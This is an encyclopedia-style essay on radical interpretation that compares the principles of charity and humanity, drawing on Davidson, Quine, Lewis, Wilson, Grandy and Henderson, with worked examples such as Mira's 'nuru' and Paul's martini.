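# Charity, humanity and the agent's own point of view: constraints on interpreting what someone believes

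## The problem of interpreting an agent from scratch

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what an agent believes, what she wants and what her words mean, with no prior knowledge of any of these. The American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced the term in 1973 and modelled it on the "radical translation" of his teacher W. V. O. Quine. Both imagined someone meeting a speaker of a wholly unknown language. The problem also arises between two speakers of English, who have to assume that they use its words in the same way. Many different assignments of beliefs, desires and meanings fit what an agent says and does, so the interpreter needs a rule for choosing among them. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity prefers an assignment on which the agent is mostly right, while one who follows the principle of humanity prefers an assignment on which he can explain her mistakes.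 Critics object that both rules replace the agent's view of the world with the interpreter's.

### Attitudes and content

Belief, desire, hope and fear are attitudes, which are states directed at a proposition. A proposition is something that can be true or false. If Anna believes that it is raining and Ben hopes that it is, they have different attitudes with the same content. If Anna also believes that her bus is late, she has two beliefs with different contents. The content of a belief is how the world has to be for the belief to be true, and the content of a desire is how the world has to be for the desire to be satisfied. Sentences also have content, which is why Anna can use one to tell Ben what she believes. An interpretation of Anna is a complete assignment of attitudes to her and of meanings to her words.

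Philosophers disagree about what it is for a mental state to have content. On one common view, beliefs are representations in the head, something like sentences in an inner code. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott attributes a different view to David Lewis and explains it by comparison with temperature. We use numbers to keep track of how hot things are because the relations among the numbers mirror the relations among the temperatures, but a kettle at 90 degrees does not represent the number 90. Similarly, we use contents to keep track of states that play different roles in producing behaviour. If one person's state leads her to coffee more often than another's does, then, other things being equal, we describe her as wanting coffee more.

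### The circle of belief and meaning

A ketch and a yawl are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, imagines that a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." She may have misjudged the position of the mast, or she may have seen it correctly and use "yawl" for the boats that you call ketches. If you knew either what she means by the word or what she believes about the boat, you could work out the other, but her remark alone gives you neither. Davidson calls her holding the sentence true the "vector of two forces" because meaning and belief produce it together.

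When a friend seems to misdescribe something, you can easily tell whether she is mistaken or uses a word differently. You know the rest of her vocabulary and can check whether she saw the thing clearly. If she did, you will probably conclude that she uses the word differently. An interpreter who starts from scratch doesn't yet know what any of the speaker's words mean. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concludes that the interpreter's evidence cannot include detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so a single theory has to account for her meanings and her beliefs at once.

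Desires raise a similar difficulty, even without language. A man who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade.

### What the interpreter may use as evidence

How bad the circle is depends on what the interpreter may observe, and Quine allowed very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his set-up. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". To test the guess, she points at another rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", and he assents. She points at an owl and he dissents. The speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent are all the evidence there is, and Quine relates them to stimulation of the senses, such as a pattern of light on the eye, rather than to the rabbit itself. The stimulus meaning of "Gavagai"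 is the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent or dissent. The translator produces a manual that pairs the speaker's sentences with sentences of her own.

Quine argued that a speaker's answers to a translator's questions leave open what the speaker's words refer to. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so the answers are consistent with "gavagai" referring to either. The translator might point to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But she first has to translate "is the same as", and the expression she chooses might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

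Davidson's interpreter has more to go on. He describes the speaker's surroundings in terms of rain and rabbits instead of light on the retina, and he knows which sentences she holds true, and when. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out the interpreter's reasoning. He observes that a speaker holds "Gavagai!" true at noon on Saturday, when she can see a rabbit. After many such observations, he generalises that speakers of her language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. He then concludes that "Gavagai!", as one of them utters it at a given time, *is* true if and only if that speaker can see a rabbit at that time. He wants a theory that gives a truth condition of this kind for every sentence of the language. The step from what speakers hold true to what is true goes beyond the observations, so he can take it only if he assumes that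 these speakers are generally right about rabbits in plain view.

Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, so Davidson seems to assume some of what he set out to find. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, his defence is that one can know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing which truth she takes it to state. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds this position unstable. He argues that anyone who thinks, as Davidson does, that meaning must be open to public view ought in the end to start from bodily movements and sounds alone.

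In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows the whole truth about a man called Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the masses and charges of his particles, his entire physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. From this the interpreter has to derive what Karl believes and desires, as expressed in our language; what he believes and desires, as expressed in his own; and what his sentences mean. The two descriptions of his attitudes are separate unknowns. Until the interpreter knows what "ownsnay isyay itewhay" means, knowing that Karl could use it to express something he believes doesn't settle whether he believes that snow is white.

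Davidson's task then becomes one part of Lewis's. The interpreter knows Karl's beliefs as expressed in Karl's language, and must translate them into ours and find the truth conditions of his sentences. Lewis suspected that this part alone might have no determinate answer, even if the whole problem does, because it leaves out what Karl does when he is not speaking. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later widened the evidence again, admitting that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as though Karl were the only one of his kind.

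### Two interpretations that fit all the evidence

Davidson's kind of evidence cannot settle an interpretation by itself, as a very small language shows. Suppose Mira's language has three sentences, and the interpreter has watched her long enough to know exactly when she holds each one true.

| Mira's sentence | When she holds it true | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smar" | An emerald is in front of her | That is an emerald | That is an emerald |
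| "Nuru" | Something green is in front of her | That is green | That is blue |
| "Smar nuru" | Always | Emeralds are green | Emeralds are blue |

On the green reading, Mira is right every time. On the blue reading, she mistakes every green thing for a blue one and is convinced that emeralds are blue. The readings are incompatible, yet each fits every observation. The blue reading is also structurally consistent, since it takes "nuru" to mean *blue* wherever the word occurs. The case simplifies one of Davidson's, about an English speaker who applies "blue" to emeralds.

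More sentences would not help. Write *m*(*s*, *t*) for the proposition that the interpreter takes sentence *s* to express at time *t*, and *B*(*t*) for the set of propositions that he takes Mira to believe at *t*. His interpretation fits the evidence if, for every sentence and every time,

Mira holds *s* true at *t* if and only if *m*(*s*, *t*) is in *B*(*t*).

The interpreter can now choose almost any meanings and let *B*(*t*) contain exactly the propositions that those meanings assign to the sentences the agent holds true at *t*. These beliefs will fit the record of what she holds true unless he assigns the same proposition to two sentences at a time when she accepts one and rejects the other. Strange meanings will give her strange beliefs, but the record doesn't rule those out. He therefore needs a further constraint on what he may take her to believe.

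A constraint based on counting mistakes could decide between the two readings of "nuru", but not between the two readings of "gavagai". The green reading of "nuru" gives Mira no mistakes, while the blue reading gives her a great many. But where there are rabbits there are undetached rabbit parts, so a speaker who says "Gavagai" truly on one reading says it truly on the other. Davidson has a similar example in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true on this reading, so counting mistakes cannot rule it out either.

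Suppose two interpretations satisfy every constraint equally well. Quine held that there is then no fact about which is correct. Davidson, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared the choice to that between Fahrenheit and centigrade, two ways of recording the same facts, provided that the interpreter sticks to one of them. The comparison fits the example of Rome and the area to the south of it better than it fits Mira's case, because the readings of Mira differ on whether she is mistaken, whereas a temperature in Fahrenheit does not contradict the same temperature in centigrade. Lewis conceded that the meanings of the parts of sentences may be indeterminate, and that several compromises may be equally good when no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly. But he would not accept that two perfect solutions could differ in beliefs, desires or truth conditions.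 A proof that they could would convince him only that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

### Finding out what she believes, and what makes it true

A constraint can answer either of two questions. The first is the practical question of how an interpreter should find out what an agent believes. For example, a visitor who asks the way to the station sensibly assumes that the people who live there know their own streets, but this assumption is no part of what it is for a resident to have a belief about the station. The second question is what makes it true that the agent believes one thing and not another. Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?" and introduced an interpreter who knows all of physics only to dramatise the question. His problem does not depend on the interpreter, because he draws his constraints from the common-sense theory of persons that, on his view,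 defines belief and desire.

Interpretationism joins the two questions by holding that having attitudes consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. Davidson wrote that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, described the intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People do this when they say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early. In the passages that Byrne quotes, Dennett claims that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer.

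Byrne works with a weaker view, which he calls interpretivism. On this view, it is a priori that someone believes a proposition if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to her. The interpreter's initial information must not include the attitudes she is looking for, or the claim becomes trivial. Byrne denies that interpretivism explains what constitutes belief. An interpreter's judgement is itself a belief, so the account assumes the kind of fact it would have to explain. Ellis draws the same distinction in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, reserving the name "constitutive interpretationism" for the stronger claim that believing consists in being interpretable.

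Ellis also asks why anyone should accept a link between belief and interpretation. A philosopher who thinks of beliefs as inner states will see no reason why every belief should be open to an observer, however well informed. Davidson argues from the conditions that a successful interpreter must meet. We can draw conclusions about the nature of belief from those conditions only if we already think that minds are fully interpretable, and Ellis finds no independent support for that in Davidson's work. If interpretationism is true, a rule that every ideal interpreter needs is part of what believing is, and there is no hidden belief for it to miss. Otherwise, an interpreter could apply the same rule flawlessly to all the evidence and still be wrong about what Mira thinks of emeralds. Lewis's position shows that a constraint may also help to determine belief without any appeal to interpreters.

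### The agent's own point of view

The complaint that an interpreter has replaced the agent's point of view with his own can mean at least three things. One is that he has ignored her evidence. For example, a woman glances at a clock that stopped in the night and believes it is ten to four. If an interpreter looks at his own watch and assumes she believes it is a quarter past five, he will not understand why she is strolling to catch a train at twenty past five.

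He may instead have ignored how she conceives of things. In an example that Elliott uses to explain Lewis, Karl watches Bernard sneak through the shadows but cannot make out who it is. In ordinary talk we might say that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking about, because Bernard is the man he sees. Karl himself would say "the person in front of me is sneaking about", and that description fits what he goes on to do. Someone who relied on the first description alone might expect him to call out Bernard's name.

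Or the interpreter may have replaced the agent's standards of reasoning and value. Suppose two passengers find their train late two mornings running. One concludes that the line is always late, and the other wants to see a few more weeks. They have the same evidence and think of the trains in the same terms, but they differ over how much evidence a conclusion needs. Lewis mentions both kinds of difference when he says that Karl's training may or may not have taught him to beware of hasty generalisation, which is a matter of reasoning, or to like raw eel, which is a matter of value.

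The same remark can reflect a speaker's evidence, her concepts or how much care she takes in judging. A companion who calls a ketch a yawl may have the sun in her eyes, may class all small two-masted boats together, or may be content to judge a boat from one quick look. An interpreter who allows for the sun has corrected for her evidence but may still be assuming that she sorts boats as he does and takes as much care over it. Davidson doubted that anyone could always tell these differences apart. He argued that when others think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to locate the difference in their beliefs rather than in their concepts.

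## Maximising agreement: the principle of charity

An interpreter who only has to fit the record of what Mira holds true can attribute almost any beliefs to her if he changes the meanings of her words to match. The principle of charity removes much of this freedom by requiring him to prefer interpretations on which she is mostly right. Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959 and applied it to a single proper name. Quine used it for logical words and for statements that seem absurd, and Davidson made it a condition of understanding anyone at all.

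### Whom Charles means by "Caesar"

Wilson imagines a man called Charles who makes exactly five statements containing the name "Caesar". Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar) and was married to Boadicea. To find out whom Charles means, Wilson looks for the individual who would make the largest number of these statements true. Julius Caesar makes the first four true. Boadicea's actual husband, Prasutagus, makes only the fifth true. Charles therefore means Julius Caesar and is wrong about whom Caesar married.

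Wilson can attribute this one mistake to Charles because he assumes we already know what Charles means by his other words, including "conquered", "Gaul" and "Boadicea". A radical interpreter doesn't know this, and he could make all five statements true by supposing that "Boadicea" is Charles's name for Calpurnia, who really was married to Caesar. Other things Charles says about Boadicea might count against this, but the interpreter would have to work out what those mean too. Because every word is in question, he has to compare interpretations of the whole language, and Wilson's rule so far covers only a single name.

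Some philosophers still prefer the narrower rule. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, defends a version of Wilson's principle, which he treats as significantly different from Quine's and Davidson's. He derives his principle from the connection between interpreting others and interpreting oneself, and ties it to first-person authority, the special standing people have when they say what they think.

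### Quine on contradictions and startling falsehoods

Quine took up Wilson's phrase in 1960, while discussing reports of "prelogical" peoples who supposedly accept contradictions. He thought such reports showed only bad translation, and he supported this with tests for recognising logical words. A translator may translate an expression as "not" if adding it to any short sentence a speaker accepts yields one she rejects, and vice versa. The translator may render an expression as "and" if she accepts the compound exactly when she would accept each part.

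Suppose he now reports that she accepts a short sentence of the form "*p* and not *p*". By the test for "and", she accepts both *p* and "not *p*". By the test for "not", she accepts "not *p*" only if she rejects *p*. She would then have to both accept and reject *p*, so at least one of his translations has failed its test. Quine limits the tests to short sentences because a speaker who accepts a long contradiction may simply be confused.

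We reason the same way about speakers of languages we know. When someone answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume that he takes the question in two senses. The Spanish sentence "No hay nada" translates word for word as "There isn't nothing", but nobody concludes that a Spaniard who says it rejects the law of double negation. But Quine could not extend the method to every logical word. The truth of "All rabbits are timid" depends on which objects "rabbits" applies to, and a speaker's answers don't show whether these are rabbits or parts of rabbits.

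Outside logic, Quine offered a maxim rather than a test. If a statement seems startlingly false, the cause is probably a hidden difference of language, because beyond a certain point bad translation is more likely than silliness in the speaker. He allowed exceptions. If a whole community firmly held a sentence true, and the translator's manual rendered it as "All rabbits are men reincarnate", Quine would accept this translation only if avoiding it made the manual much more complicated. He was weighing the strangeness of the belief against the complexity of the manual, whereas Wilson counted true statements.

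### Coherence and correspondence

Davidson was already applying charity to whole languages in 1967, and by 1991 he had divided it into two principles, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as follows. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker largely reasons in accordance with the laws of logic. This helps him identify her words for "not", "and" and "if", and work out how her sentences are built. Under the principle of correspondence, he assumes that most of her beliefs about her surroundings are true. He relies on this assumption most when she talks about things in plain view, because they act on her most directly. The further a belief is from what she can observe, the more ways she could have gone wrong in forming it.

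An interpreter needs to know a speaker's beliefs to work out what her words mean, but he also needs to know what her words mean to work out her beliefs. He uses correspondence to get started. He first assumes that her beliefs are true and works out the meanings of her words on that basis. He then uses those meanings to work out what she believes, including any false beliefs.

Suppose he has recorded 200 occasions on which Mira held "Nuru" true. On 196 of them, something green was in front of her, and on the other four, a grey stone was in front of her under a green awning. If "nuru" means *green*, she was wrong four times. If it means *green, or grey and under a green awning*, she was right every time. An interpreter who cared only about making her right would have to choose the second meaning.

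Davidson avoids this result by qualifying the policy. The interpreter should, as far as possible, find conditions that he thinks hold just when the speaker holds her sentences true. But he should also consider simplicity, the effects of social conditioning and what he knows about "explicable error". *Green* is the simpler meaning, and light through a green awning makes grey stones look green. The interpreter therefore takes "nuru" to mean *green* and concludes that on four occasions Mira falsely believed that a stone was green.

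A second formulation of correspondence gives different results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interpreter who imagines himself in the speaker's position and attributes to her what he would believe there. Suppose he can see a rabbit behind a wall but the speaker, Mira, cannot. He will credit her with a belief about the rabbit if he considers only what is true nearby, but not if he considers what he would believe from where she is standing. The encyclopedia therefore calls the phrase "maximising agreement" misleading, since the interpreter should use what he knows of her history and psychology and attribute a false belief where that is more reasonable. Richard Grandy based a rival principle on a similar idea in 1973.

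The two principles can also conflict, as Amoretti and colleagues point out. A set of beliefs can be almost entirely true but contain a contradiction, or be consistent but mostly false. One reading of a diary might give the writer forty true beliefs and one false belief that contradicts them. Another might give her thirty true beliefs and eleven false ones, all consistent with each other. Correspondence favours the first reading and coherence the second. Davidson gives no rule for weighing the two principles against each other, but asks which reading makes better sense of the writer.

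### Why Davidson thought charity unavoidable

Davidson argues that an interpreter has no choice about being charitable. The interpreter cannot discover what a speaker believes without knowing what she means, or what she means without knowing what she believes, so Davidson concludes that the interpreter can begin only by assuming general agreement. Davidson thinks it makes no sense to worry that this assumption might cause massive error, because until the interpreter has systematically matched her sentences with his own, "there are no mistakes to make".

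The assumption still allows disagreement. Davidson argues that two people can disagree about something only if they agree about enough else to have a common topic. For Mira and her interpreter to disagree about whether a stone is green, they must both take it to be a stone, and he must have some reason to think that her word is a colour word.

Davidson defends coherence in a similar way. He holds that being largely rational is part of what it takes to have thoughts and speak a language. So, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interpreter who assumes that a speaker is rational is neither guessing at her intelligence nor doing her a favour. If the interpreter cannot find enough consistency in what someone does, he has nothing to interpret.

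The argument shows that an interpreter needs some substantial assumption about what a speaker believes, but it is less clear that he has to assume she agrees with him. Suppose he has examined her eyes and knows that she sees everything a metre to the left of where it is. He could begin by assuming that she is wrong about the position of every object by that distance. He would still be assuming that she is right about what the objects are, so the case removes only part of the agreement that Davidson requires. But it shows that an interpreter can sometimes use knowledge of how a speaker goes wrong instead of assuming that she is right.

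Davidson's choice of evidence also matters a great deal. Lewis's interpreter may use everything Karl does, including what he does without speaking. If Karl is hungry and walks straight to a cupboard, the interpreter has some reason to think Karl believes there is food in it, though he must also assume that Karl wants to eat. The interpreter can reach this conclusion without assuming anything about what Karl's words mean or agreeing that the cupboard contains food.

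### The argument against massive error

So far charity has been a policy for interpreters, but Davidson drew from it the much stronger conclusion that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. If he is right, a sceptic cannot coherently suggest that all our beliefs might fit together and yet be almost entirely false.

One of Davidson's arguments is that a false belief needs a background of true ones to give it a subject. In 1975 he asked how sure we can be that some of the ancients believed the earth to be flat. We identify the earth partly as one of several large, cool, solid bodies that circle a hot star. If the ancients believed none of this, they may not have been thinking about the earth at all. Each further mistake we attribute to them makes it less clear what they were mistaken about.

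Davidson's example is weaker than his general claim. The ancients did not know that the earth circles the sun, but most of us would say that they had false beliefs about it because they stood on it, dug it and sailed round parts of it. Davidson could reply that they also had many true beliefs about fields and coastlines, but he would then be relying on their everyday beliefs and not on astronomy.

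Jonathan Bennett raised a more general difficulty. Imagine a community whose beliefs are mostly false, and an interpreter who has grown up with the same beliefs. He would understand its members easily because he agrees with them on almost everything, even though most of what they agree on is false. Ward (1989), in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*, accepts that Davidson's point about subject matter does not answer this. Davidson holds that a belief gets its content from its place in a pattern of other beliefs, but Ward argues, following Colin McGinn, that it doesn't follow that the beliefs in the pattern are true.

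### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson needed a way to argue from agreement to truth, so he imagined an interpreter who is never wrong. The argument usually runs as follows.

1. There could be an omniscient interpreter, all of whose beliefs about the world are true.
2. He could interpret any speaker, and he would do it as every other interpreter does, by means of charity.
3. Whoever interprets a speaker by means of charity finds that she agrees with him about most things.
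4. So the omniscient interpreter would find that she agrees with him about most things.
5. Since everything he believes is true, most of the beliefs that he attributes to her are true.
6. His interpretation of her is correct.
7. So most of her beliefs are true.

Steps 4, 5 and 7 follow from the others, which leaves four premises to test. In defence of premise 1, Ward says that a sceptic who cannot conceive of an omniscient interpreter could not conceive of any belief being true, and that no argument could answer such a sceptic. I doubt the first claim, because I can imagine being right about the weather even if I can't imagine someone who is right about everything. But Davidson could rely instead on an interpreter who is right about the speaker and her surroundings, which is easier to grant.

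Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that the argument works only if the omniscient interpreter exists. If he does not, we know only what he would find if he did, and the speaker's beliefs might be different in a world that contained him. Anthony Brueckner replied that it is enough if an interpreter in another possible world could know everything about the speaker's world and interpret her as she is in it.

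Premise 2 is harder to defend. An omniscient interpreter knows every truth, including what the speaker believes and what her words mean, so he does not need charity. If she is wrong about nearly everything, he already knows that, and assuming she is mostly right could only mislead him. We could suppose instead that he knows everything except her beliefs and meanings, and must work these out. He would then use charity and find her mostly right, but a sceptic could say that he had misread her.

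The argument relies on premise 6 here. We can be sure that a charitable interpretation is correct only if satisfying charity is part of what it is to have those beliefs. An interpretationist can make this constitutive claim if he agrees that every interpreter needs charity among his rules, but the sceptic need not be an interpretationist. The omniscient interpreter illustrates the consequences of the claim but gives the sceptic no new reason to believe it.

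Bennett attacked premise 3, saying that the idea of an omniscient interpreter only reminds us how implausible it is that an interpreter must share most of a speaker's beliefs. Surely, he argued, someone who knew everything could understand a person who was wrong about most things, and could do so better than we can. Ward replies that Bennett assumes what he has to prove, namely that it is intelligible for a person to be mostly wrong. That is fair, but Davidson's premise already rules this possibility out, so the sceptic can make the same complaint about Davidson.

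Ward reverses the direction of the argument, so that we interpret the omniscient being. If we can make sense of an omniscient speaker at all, we must in principle be able to interpret what he says. Interpretation requires a shared body of beliefs, so we must share one with him. Since all of his beliefs are true, ours cannot be comprehensively false. This version avoids the question of how an omniscient interpreter would proceed. Ward answers doubts about whether we could understand such a being in practice by supposing that the being speaks our language.

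This version of the argument is weakest on how many beliefs must be shared. A child and an astronomer can talk about the sun because both believe that it is bright and that it goes out of sight in the evening, even if the child's many other beliefs about it are all false. Similarly, we might share enough true beliefs with an omniscient speaker to understand him and still be wrong in most of what we think. Ward's argument therefore rules out a person with no true beliefs more convincingly than it rules out a person whose beliefs are mostly false.

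In 1983, Davidson gave a further argument that doesn't involve an omniscient being. In the simplest cases, he said, an interpreter has to identify what a belief is about by finding what causes it. If rabbits regularly cause Mira to hold "Gavagai" true, then that sentence is about rabbits, and she will usually be right when she holds it true. This argument supports the truth of plain perceptual beliefs, which are also correspondence's main concern. It gives much less support to beliefs about history, medicine or the gods, whose causes are often other people's words.

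### Why "most" cannot be a count

Ward explains that the conclusion that most of our beliefs are true can't be a claim about a proportion, because we may have infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones. Suppose a parcel weighs three kilograms and Mira believes that it weighs four. She presumably also believes that it weighs more than 3.1 kilograms, 3.11, 3.111 and so on, and these beliefs are all false. But she also believes that it weighs more than 1.1 kilograms, 1.11, 1.111 and so on, and these are all true. Neither list ends, so there is no fact about whether true or false beliefs make up the larger share.

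If we count only the beliefs that people put into words, the result depends on how much they say about each subject. Suppose Charles adds that Caesar's wife was queen of the Iceni, that she led a revolt against Rome, that she burned Colchester and that she burned London. Five of his nine statements are now true of Prasutagus and four are true of Julius Caesar. By Wilson's rule, Charles has been talking about Prasutagus all along, though he has only elaborated on one mistake.

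In 1974 Davidson used the word "optimise". Ward quotes Bruce Vermazen's explanation that what matters is which sorts of belief agree, and that the important ones seem to lie near the centre of the network Quine pictured. One way to make this precise is to give each belief *b* a weight *w*(*b*) and score an interpretation by the sum of *w*(*b*) × *t*(*b*), where *t*(*b*) is 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false. If every weight is 1, the sum is infinite for almost anyone. If the weights shrink quickly enough along a list like the one about the parcel, the sum is finite and the interpreter can compare scores. He can also give little weight to Charles's additional statements about Caesar's wife, since they all come from the same confusion.

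Davidson did not say how much weight to give different beliefs, and his two principles suggest different answers. In Quine's picture, logic lies at the centre of the network of beliefs and experience touches it only at the edges. Coherence therefore gives most weight to logic at the centre, while correspondence gives most weight to observation at the edges. A charitable interpreter can most easily find someone wrong about the beliefs in between, such as theories, rumours and religious doctrines. In ordinary practice, too, we readily suppose that a stranger has odd views about medicine, but not that she fails to notice a bus.

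It also matters whose network of beliefs the interpreter uses to assign weights. To Quine's imagined villagers, the belief that rabbits are men reincarnate might be more important than any belief about how many rabbits are in the field, and they might give up many other beliefs before that one. An interpreter who assigns weights by what is central to him will treat it as a marginal error, although by the villagers' weights it would be one of the first things to get right.

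### When the interpreter is wrong

An interpreter can assume that Mira believes what is true, or that she believes what he believes. He cannot tell these rules apart when he applies them, because he can only rely on his own opinion of what is true. But when he is mistaken, the rules attribute different beliefs to her.

Suppose a pond contains frogs and toads, but the interpreter thinks they are all frogs. Mira always correctly calls the frogs "brek" and the toads "dulo". The interpreter hears two words for what he takes to be one kind of animal, so he looks for a difference he recognises. The toads have drier skin, so he decides that "dulo" means *dry frog*. He now thinks he and Mira agree completely, but he has attributed to her his own false belief that the animals are all frogs and missed her true belief that there are two kinds.

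He might still find out if he notices that dogs fall ill after biting the animals she calls "dulo" and never after biting the others. That would be evidence that she is keeping track of something he had overlooked. He could then change his mind about the pond and reinterpret her, but only if he treats agreement as provisional. Someone determined to maximise agreement could explain away the sick dogs and keep his translation.

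The difference is more serious if charity is supposed to determine what Mira believes. Two interpreters with different opinions about the pond would each conclude that she agreed with him. If agreement with an interpreter fixed her beliefs, she would believe different things relative to each. The rule that favours truth does not have this consequence, because the facts about the pond are the same whoever is interpreting her. Davidson's formulations mix the two rules. He writes of conditions that "actually obtain" and adds in brackets that they do so "in our own opinion".

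Davidson later moved away from the language of agreement, and by 1984, Amoretti and colleagues report, he said the aim was to optimise understanding. In an interview with the philosopher Ernie Lepore, he called "charity" a misnomer, since the principle states a condition for understanding people and has nothing to do with being kind to them. He also called it "rational accommodation", according to Lander University. On this later view, when Mira calls a grey stone "nuru", the interpreter should ask which reading best explains her remark, and may conclude that she is wrong about the stone.

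## Minimising unexplained error: the principle of humanity

Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in 1973. An interpreter who follows it prefers interpretations on which an agent's beliefs, desires and surroundings are related in the same way as ours. The interpreter can attribute many false beliefs to the agent, as long as we might have formed the same ones in her position. Lewis also wrote of "principles of humanity", but he meant limits on which beliefs and desires it is reasonable to attribute to anyone.

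### Interpreting people in order to predict them

Siantonas (2023) explains in *Knowledge and Content* that Grandy based his argument for the principle on the idea that the main purpose of translation is to predict behaviour. We translate what someone says to find out what she believes and wants, and we use that to work out what she will do. We don't yet know her beliefs and desires, but we know how our own are connected, so we can use ourselves as a model. We ask what we would think, say and do in her position, and choose the translation that best fits the answer.

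A translation is no use for this purpose if the connections it draws between someone's beliefs and desires are "too bizarre for us to make sense of", as Grandy put it. Siantonas imagines a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but believes he will look clumsy. We know how strongly people feel about weddings, so we predict that he will dance. If a translator instead reported that the man wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve Leeds United's shots on goal, we couldn't tell whether he wants Leeds to win, let alone what he will do next. Even if his belief about Leeds were true, that wouldn't help us predict what he will do.

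The argument rests on explanation as well as prediction. A historian who reads a dead woman's letters has nothing left to predict, but if the historian translates them so that the woman's beliefs have no intelligible connection with her actions, the historian can't explain why the woman did anything.

### The man with a martini

Grandy used an example to show that his principle was better than one that maximises truth. Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." He is looking at a man who is drinking a martini but is not a philosopher. There is also a philosopher drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who only wanted to make Paul's remark true would take him to mean the man in the garden. But surely Paul is talking about the man in front of him and has mistaken him for a philosopher. In Paul's place, we could easily make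 that mistake, but we would have nothing to say about a man we didn't know was there.

Suppose instead that the man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass. If Paul means this man, he has two false beliefs, but if he means the man in the garden, he has one true belief. The probabilities in the table are invented and represent how likely someone standing where Paul is would be to form the beliefs.

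| Whom Paul means | What Paul believes about him | True beliefs | Probability of forming the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man in the garden | He is a philosopher with a martini | 1 of 1 | 0.01 |
| The man in front of Paul | He has a martini, and he is a philosopher | 0 of 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |

An interpreter who counts true beliefs will take Paul's belief to be about the man in the garden. But someone in Paul's place is 18 times as likely to make both mistakes as to form the true belief. This ratio comes from multiplying the probabilities of the two mistakes, which assumes that they are independent. It also gives the true belief a probability of 0.01, to allow for a small chance that another guest has told Paul about the man.

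More generally, let *E* stand for an agent's evidence, position, memory and habits of thought, and let *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ be the beliefs that an interpretation attributes to her. The interpretation's score is

P(*b*₁ and … and *b*ₙ | *E*).

Adding a belief cannot raise this score, so the interpreter should compare interpretations that cover the same questions. For example, Paul might mean the man in the garden but also think the man in front of him has a martini. That reading scores 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the other reading is now 20 times as likely.

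If Paul means the man in the garden, his remark contains no mistake, so an interpreter who only minimised unexplained errors would have to accept this reading. The score counts against this reading because it also penalises a true belief that Paul had almost no way of forming.

Grandy himself gave a stricter reason for rejecting the garden reading. He said that we hold a causal theory of belief, on which Paul cannot have beliefs about the man in the garden because nothing connects him causally with that man. On this theory the probability would be 0, unless another guest had mentioned the man. Grandy derived a causal theory of knowledge from this, since knowledge requires belief, and a causal theory of reference. His claim looks too strong if it applies to every belief, because someone can believe that the first baby born next year will weigh less than five kilograms, although that baby has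 not yet affected her. But the party example doesn't depend on the stricter claim, because a low probability is enough to reject the reading.

### What explains a mistake

To explain a mistake, an interpreter looks for facts about the agent that made it likely. Paul may have had misleading evidence, such as his host telling him that the man by the piano was a philosopher. He may be standing too far away to tell water from gin. He may have confused the man with someone he met last year. Or he may think that anyone with a beard and a corduroy jacket is probably a philosopher, forgetting how few philosophers there are. Each of these facts would make one of the mistakes more likely. If the host had misled him, for instance, the probability might rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

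In a 1993 book, the philosopher David Henderson made explanation the interpreter's basic aim, a rule he called the principle of explicability. Toadvine's *Hermeneutics and the Principle of Explicability* describes Henderson's objection to the usual view of charity, on which interpreters must find people rational. No interpretation has ever made anyone out to be fully rational and right about everything, so no interpretation would be adequate by that standard. Defenders of charity had answered by making exceptions for certain stages of interpretation and certain kinds of error. Henderson thought these exceptions pointed to a more basic rule.

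Henderson limits charity to the early stage of interpretation, when an interpreter needs it to arrive at a rough translation. The interpreter needs this translation to identify the speaker's apparent mistakes precisely enough to investigate them, and to question her about them. Charity matters less as he learns more. An apparent mistake doesn't immediately count against his translation, because he may lack the information or the theory that would explain it. If he still can't explain it once he has worked out most of the language, he may have to revise his earlier assumptions.

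Surprisingly accurate beliefs need explaining too. Suppose a translator reports that a villager with no telescope believes that Jupiter has four large moons. The belief is true, so an interpreter who maximises truth would welcome it. One who follows Henderson would ask how the villager found out, and would suspect the translation if he found no answer. He would treat Paul's supposed belief about the man in the garden the same way.

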